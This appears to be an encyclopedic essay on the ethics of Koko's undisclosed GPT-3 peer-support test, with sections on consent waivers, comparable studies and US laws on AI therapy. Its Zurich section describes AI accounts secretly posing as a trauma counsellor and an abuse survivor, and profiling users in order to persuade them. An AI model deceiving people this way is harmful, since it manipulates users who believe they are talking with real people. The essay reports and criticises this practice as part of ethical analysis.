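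Eric Perakslis, of the Duke Clinical Research Institute, doubted that the data were anonymous, since participants had given details such as their age, gender identity and sexual identity. Those three details alone would rarely identify a stranger among users of several large platforms, but they could if combined with other information. More seriously, he said the study did nothing to protect people from interactions that made them feel worse, and he asked whether anyone had tracked what happened to them later. Morris replied that Koko had monitored effects beyond the first ten minutes, and that the usual hotline referral involves no follow-up.

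None of this supports Morris's claim about the October test. Stony Brook decided that its researchers were not studying human subjects, which is different from finding a study exempt, and Harvard's board approved an analysis. Both decisions also depended on a university and Koko dividing the work, but Koko worked alone in October.

### When a board can waive consent

Morris had a practical argument against asking for consent in the crisis-resources trial. He said that a request at that moment would "churn out a ton of people" and block their access to help. He also pointed out, correctly, that IRBs often let researchers go ahead without consent. Under the Common Rule, as set out by HHS, a board may do so only if it finds and documents that:

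1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, which means no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they need identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in a form that doesn't identify people.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
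5. The subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Morris's argument bears mainly on the second condition. A trial might be impossible without a waiver if nearly everyone in a crisis would leave when they saw a consent question. But a study can still be possible with a smaller sample, and Koko could have measured how many people a short question put off. Koko could also have shown the hotline number to everyone who declined to take part, which would have given them the same help as the control group, who received only that number.

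The argument is weaker still for the October test, because a recipient who declined could have had an ordinary reply from a human helper, perhaps a minute later. A board might have accepted that a GPT-3 draft checked by a person posed minimal risk, but it would have had less reason to find that Koko could not ask for consent. It could also have approved a shortened form of consent, since the rule lets boards omit or change some of the usual elements.

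Koko could easily have met the last condition. Its chatbot had sent users follow-up questions in 2017, so it could have messaged recipients after the October test to explain what GPT-3 had done. No account of the test mentions such a message.

### Koko's plans for outside review

In January 2023, Morris told Gizmodo that whether work like Koko's should go through an IRB was "an important question" for the whole industry. Koko had already announced that its clinical advisory board would discuss IRB approval. A week or so after the thread, Morris wrote to NBC that Koko was looking at ways to set up a third-party IRB process to review changes to its product. He wanted to exceed the industry's standard and show other nonprofits what was possible.

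An outside IRB would have differed from an advisory board chosen by Koko, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires an IRB to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest can't take part in a review, except to provide information. Koko's small size would not have been an obstacle in principle, because the Common Rule allows an organisation to rely on a board that somebody else operates. It is unclear whether Koko ever set up the process that Morris described.

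## What the case was used to argue about testing AI on vulnerable people

Koko's promise to look into outside review was voluntary. Koko's critics wanted rules or practices that would also apply to other companies, but their proposals differed, and some would have made little difference to the people who received GPT-3's replies in October 2022.

### What the critics wanted

Emily Bender told Vice that experiments like Koko's, if anyone runs them at all, need a clear research question and an ethical review before launch. Under a law like Maryland's, which requires such a review regardless of who funds the study, Koko's lack of federal funding would not have exempted it. A review board would probably have asked how Koko planned to keep out children and people in crisis, what the notice would say, and how anyone would find out if a draft had hurt someone.

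But the requirement would cover only research, and Koko could have kept calling its test a product feature. Review doesn't guarantee consent either. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination across countries* used Meta's A/B testing platform to compare vaccination adverts in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's review board found the study exempt, and the researchers asked nobody for consent, since only Meta could see data about individuals.

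Caitlin Seeley's demand that services disclose AI authorship is easier to meet. Popular Science noted that Woebot, a mental health chatbot Morris had cited, tells users from the start that they are talking to a chatbot. A disclosure rule would have given Koko's recipients a clearer label, but it would not have given them a choice or made the drafts safer.

John Torous was more concerned with what happens after a test. He told Gizmodo that academic research also has standards for sharing data, so that one experiment can build on another, and that digital mental health companies often ignore them and leave failed experiments unpublished. Koko is an odd example, because Morris publicised a test he regarded as a failure. But he left out the detail that would have made it useful to others. A duty to publish would not have helped the 4,000 recipients, though it might spare other people the same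 test.

Bender's question about who is accountable for a harmful suggestion applies to a different weakness, Koko's reliance on lightly trained volunteers to catch bad drafts. If Koko had been clearly answerable for whatever its tool drafted, it would have had a stronger reason to screen the drafts before helpers saw them. But liability usually follows an injury, and nobody has reported one from the October test. A recipient who merely felt deceived would have gained little from this accountability.

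Bender and Elizabeth Marquis, a user-experience researcher, also agreed that people with lived experience of mental illness, community advocates and mental health experts should help to develop such tools, rather than just appear in them as anonymous data. This may be the most underrated proposal. In roughly hour-long interviews, the 15 people who tried PeerPen, an AI writing tool for peer supporters, raised most of the objections to comforting messages drafted by a machine. Koko could have held a similar number of conversations before October, but no account of the test mentions any. A panel of users cannot consent for everyone else, but it could have warned Koko that the label was unclear.

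Consultation also answers a complaint that can remain even when a study's benefits outweigh its risks. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (2014) analysed the dispute over an earlier Facebook experiment and found that the two sides were arguing about different things. Defenders weighed the arguments for and against such studies, while critics questioned how the studies cast some people as scientists and others as subjects. Much of the Koko dispute followed the same pattern. Morris replied that the test had added no risk, but the people he was answering wanted to know why he had been the one to decide.

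### The objections to more scrutiny

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer had argued years earlier that outrage at company experiments is often misplaced. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she notes that businesses, doctors and lawmakers constantly introduce new practices, usually without being required to show evidence of safety or benefit. She concludes that responsible innovators should test continuously. She uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to be more suspicious of a company that randomly gives people one of two versions than of one that gives everyone a single untested version. In an op-ed described on the blog of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), she and the psychologist Christopher Chabris went further and argued that an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing a hunch on everyone.

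The argument poses a problem for Koko's critics. Koko would probably have attracted less anger if it had switched on GPT-3 permanently, without comparing results or telling anyone, than it did by trying the feature for a few days, looking at the ratings and withdrawing it.

Larger companies change their products in this way. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News, for *Your New Therapist*, that OpenAI engineers had estimated that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT users relied on it for mental health support, when it had roughly 800 million users. That is 40 to 80 million people. An update to the model can change the replies they all receive, and OpenAI doesn't need an ethics board's permission to release one.

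Psychologists disagree about how common the illusion is. Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations on it, and concluded that aversion to experiments "is neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct repetition reproduced the effect perfectly, and that the variations changed too many things at once to show why it sometimes disappeared. The subtitle of *Critical Condition* gives a rival account, that people don't dislike a corporate experiment more than they dislike its worst condition.

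The rival account fits Koko better, because Meyer's illusion concerns experiments that compare two things nobody would mind. Many of Koko's critics minded one of the things being compared, which was comfort drafted by a machine under a vague label, and they could have made the same complaint about a permanent feature. Meyer accepts that society has good reason to require evidence before the general release of some innovations, such as new drugs and medical devices. Her argument leaves open whether a tool that writes to distressed teenagers should meet the same requirement. It does suggest that any duty to tell recipients should apply equally to tests and permanent features, since otherwise a company could avoid the duty by releasing a feature without testing it.

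Delay is a more practical worry. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) tested an AI that conducted psychiatric interviews with adult volunteers. The study was approved only after an "extended" review, partly because nobody could specify in advance where a free-form conversation would go. A small nonprofit that had to wait months to reword a button would stop improving its service. But a rule could separate minor changes, such as Koko's experiments with colours, from changes to who or what answers a person in distress, such as its October feature.

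Another fear is that public anger teaches companies to keep quiet. Meyer and five other ethicists warned of this after the Facebook dispute in *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (2014), a Nature article that 28 more ethicists signed. Morris's experience fits the warning. He told Gizmodo that he had posted the thread to be as transparent as possible. More than 1,200 people replied, most of them critical according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, and he concluded that he should not have discussed the matter on Twitter. Another founder could easily conclude that Morris should not have posted about the test at all.

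Criticizing companies that disclose their tests may lead others to keep theirs secret, but nobody knows how often this happens because secret tests can't be counted. This risk is a better reason to require companies to publish their tests than to soften the criticism. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose will take the blame for a practice they share with others.

### Could Koko have run the test with consent?

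A team at the University of Washington had already studied much the same idea with consent. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of HAILEY, a program that reads a post and a helper's unfinished reply and suggests sentences to insert or replace. The team recruited 300 helpers from TalkLife, a peer-support platform like Koko, between April and September 2021. The paper was public by March 2022, seven months before Koko's test, and appeared in a journal in January 2023, the month of Morris's thread.

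The helpers saw a consent form on the first page of the study. The researchers randomly assigned 139 of them to have access to HAILEY and 161 to write alone. Each helper answered ten old TalkLife posts on a separate site, after the researchers had filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm. Other TalkLife users compared the replies without knowing the original posters. They found the assisted reply more empathic 46.9% of the time and the unassisted one 37.4% of the time, and rated the two equal in the remaining cases. The university's review board had found the study exempt, the same status Morris claimed for his own test.

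The HAILEY study also reported a count of problems, which Koko never did. Helpers could flag unsafe or inappropriate material, and they flagged 2.9% of the program's suggestions, mostly for being irrelevant. Six flags, or 0.18% of all the posts and suggestions, deserved further attention, including one for an offensive suggestion. At a similar rate, Koko's 15,000 to 30,000 assisted messages would have involved a few dozen worrying drafts. This is only a rough guide to what Koko relied on its helpers to catch, because GPT-3 was a different model.

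So consent was clearly practical for helpers, but the HAILEY study did not address the harder question of whether it is practical for recipients. The people who had written the posts never saw the new replies, and TalkLife, rather than the writers, agreed to the use of the posts. Sharma and colleagues explained that asking people in distress to rate the empathy of a reply "involves ethical risks", and left that work to future studies. Koko's ratings had faults, but they came from the people the replies were meant to comfort.

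The PeerPen study shows how seeking consent can limit the size of a study. Kim and colleagues had approval from a review board, obtained informed consent and used a mock-up of Reddit, so no real poster received a reply. They asked moderators of mental health communities for permission to recruit, but several refused because their members were vulnerable or their communities had norms about research. The study ended up with 15 participants, eight of whom mostly read such forums without posting. A sample of that size is enough to learn what worries people but far too small to measure whether assisted replies are better.

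Other researchers have obtained consent from people seeking help. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a trial in which Afghan women consented beforehand and the chatbot told them at the start of every conversation that it was not human. Approval inside Afghanistan was not feasible, so Kyoto University's ethics committee approved the trial. In June 2023, five months after the Koko dispute, the commercial review board WCG approved a trial by Woebot's makers that compared their scripted chatbot with a version using generative AI. Every participant consented.

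The Woebot trial is also relevant to the worry that asking for consent spoils the comparison. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports that 66% of the generative group correctly identified which version they had, compared with 34% of the scripted group. If participants were choosing between two answers, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, so their guesses were no better than chance. People can agree to a trial without knowing which version they will get. Koko could have asked recipients whether they would accept some replies drafted by AI, then told them afterwards which ones were.

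Koko could also feasibly have recruited enough people for a test with consent. Suppose recipients rate 60% of ordinary replies good, and Koko wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. With one rating per person and the usual 5% significance threshold, it needs about 1,470 people in each group, or just over 2,900 in all. If only a quarter of those asked agreed, Koko would have to ask nearly 12,000. The October test reached about 4,000 recipients in a few days, so a version with consent might have taken a week or two. The people who agreed would probably have been keener on AI than those who refused, and the result would apply only to them, but they are also the people Koko could fairly have offered the feature to.

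*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model with human peer counsellors without running a live experiment, and the final version of the paper, published in October 2026, cites the criticism of Koko in explaining why. The researchers took transcripts of 27 public counselling sessions led by humans, kept the clients' side, and had the model write new replies for the counsellor. Three clinical psychologists judged both versions and found that the model kept more closely to the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy but tended to lecture.

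This design exposed no one to the model, but the clients were responding to a human counsellor, so the study could not show how they would have responded to the model. If every researcher avoided live tests, evidence about such responses would come mainly from companies, whose products people in distress already use.

### Facebook and the University of Zurich

Two other experiments on people who had not consented are useful comparisons, partly because a university had some say in each. The first, by Facebook, became public in June 2014. Vergano (2014), in *Q&A*, reported that for a week in 2012 the company had changed how many positive or negative posts from friends nearly 700,000 users saw, and found that emotions spread between users "in a small way". The second became public in April 2025, when the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out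 of an opinion, said that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there.

| | Koko, 2022 | Facebook, 2012 | Zurich, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 4,000 seeking emotional support | Nearly 700,000 ordinary users | Members of a debating forum |
| What changed | A machine drafted replies that a human sent | The mix of friends' posts in the news feed | AI accounts argued while posing as people |
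| Notice at the time | A line crediting Koko Bot | None | None |
| Ethics review | None | Cornell decided that its researchers' part needed no review | A faculty committee reviewed the plan and gave non-binding advice |

Cornell, where one of the Facebook study's authors worked, reasoned that its researchers had seen only the results and had not collected the data. Stony Brook's later decision about Koko's crisis-resources trial was similar. In both cases the university considered only its own small part of the work, and no independent board reviewed what the company was doing to its users.

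The Zurich study is harder to reconcile with the view that ethics review would have solved the problem at Koko. According to the university, its committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging, and had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which forbade undisclosed AI comments. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling anyone on the forum. Their AI accounts claimed to be, among others, a trauma counsellor and a male survivor of statutory rape. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the age, gender and politics of the user they were replying to from that user's past posts. After the study was exposed, the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

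The deception in the Zurich study was far worse than anything Koko is known to have done, because Koko's senders were real people and its messages carried some notice of the AI's involvement. But Koko's users were looking for comfort, whereas the Zurich forum's members had come to argue. The Facebook study involved many more people than either, but it only rearranged posts their friends had written.

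*Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, in Nautilus, reports Meyer's view that people "freaked out" only when Facebook randomly assigned them to see roughly what they would have seen anyway. That point does not apply to the Zurich study, where the researchers added invented people to the conversation, and it applies only partly to Koko. After the uproar, Facebook announced an internal review process for its research in October 2014, but employees ran it and outsiders had no power to stop a study.

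### What US law now requires

Several states have passed laws since 2025 regulating AI products that offer therapy or companionship. None of the laws described here requires an ethics board to approve an experiment.

Illinois has the strictest law on AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Even licensed professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Fines reach $10,000 per violation. But the act exempts peer support, which it defines as encouragement and guidance from people with lived experience, without clinical intervention. Koko would probably rely on this exemption, since it tells users that its helpers are not therapists. It is unsettled whether a reply still counts as peer support if AI drafts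 it and a volunteer sends it.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. The law defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. New York has required similar notices and crisis protocols for AI companions since November 2025.

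The October test would probably fall outside both laws, because GPT-3 supplied single replies and did not maintain a relationship with the recipient. Even if California's law did apply, its disclosure rule would be a poor match, because it is meant for people who mistake a chatbot for a human, and a human did send Koko's replies. A second Californian law, AB 489, prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care, which Koko did not do.

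Utah's May 2025 law on mental health chatbots is more relevant. It requires that users be told clearly that the chatbot is AI before they can begin. But it covers systems that hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, and GPT-3 never conversed with Koko's recipients.

None of these statutes mentions Koko, and later events explain them better. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, campaigned for it alongside Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit did cite Koko, in *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, as an example of the grey area between complying with the law and using AI ethically.

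That grey area is still large for peer support. Illinois now requires licensed therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI to transcribe a session. If its exemption for peer support covers AI drafts, a volunteer on a service like Koko could send a teenager a reply written entirely by AI without asking for consent.
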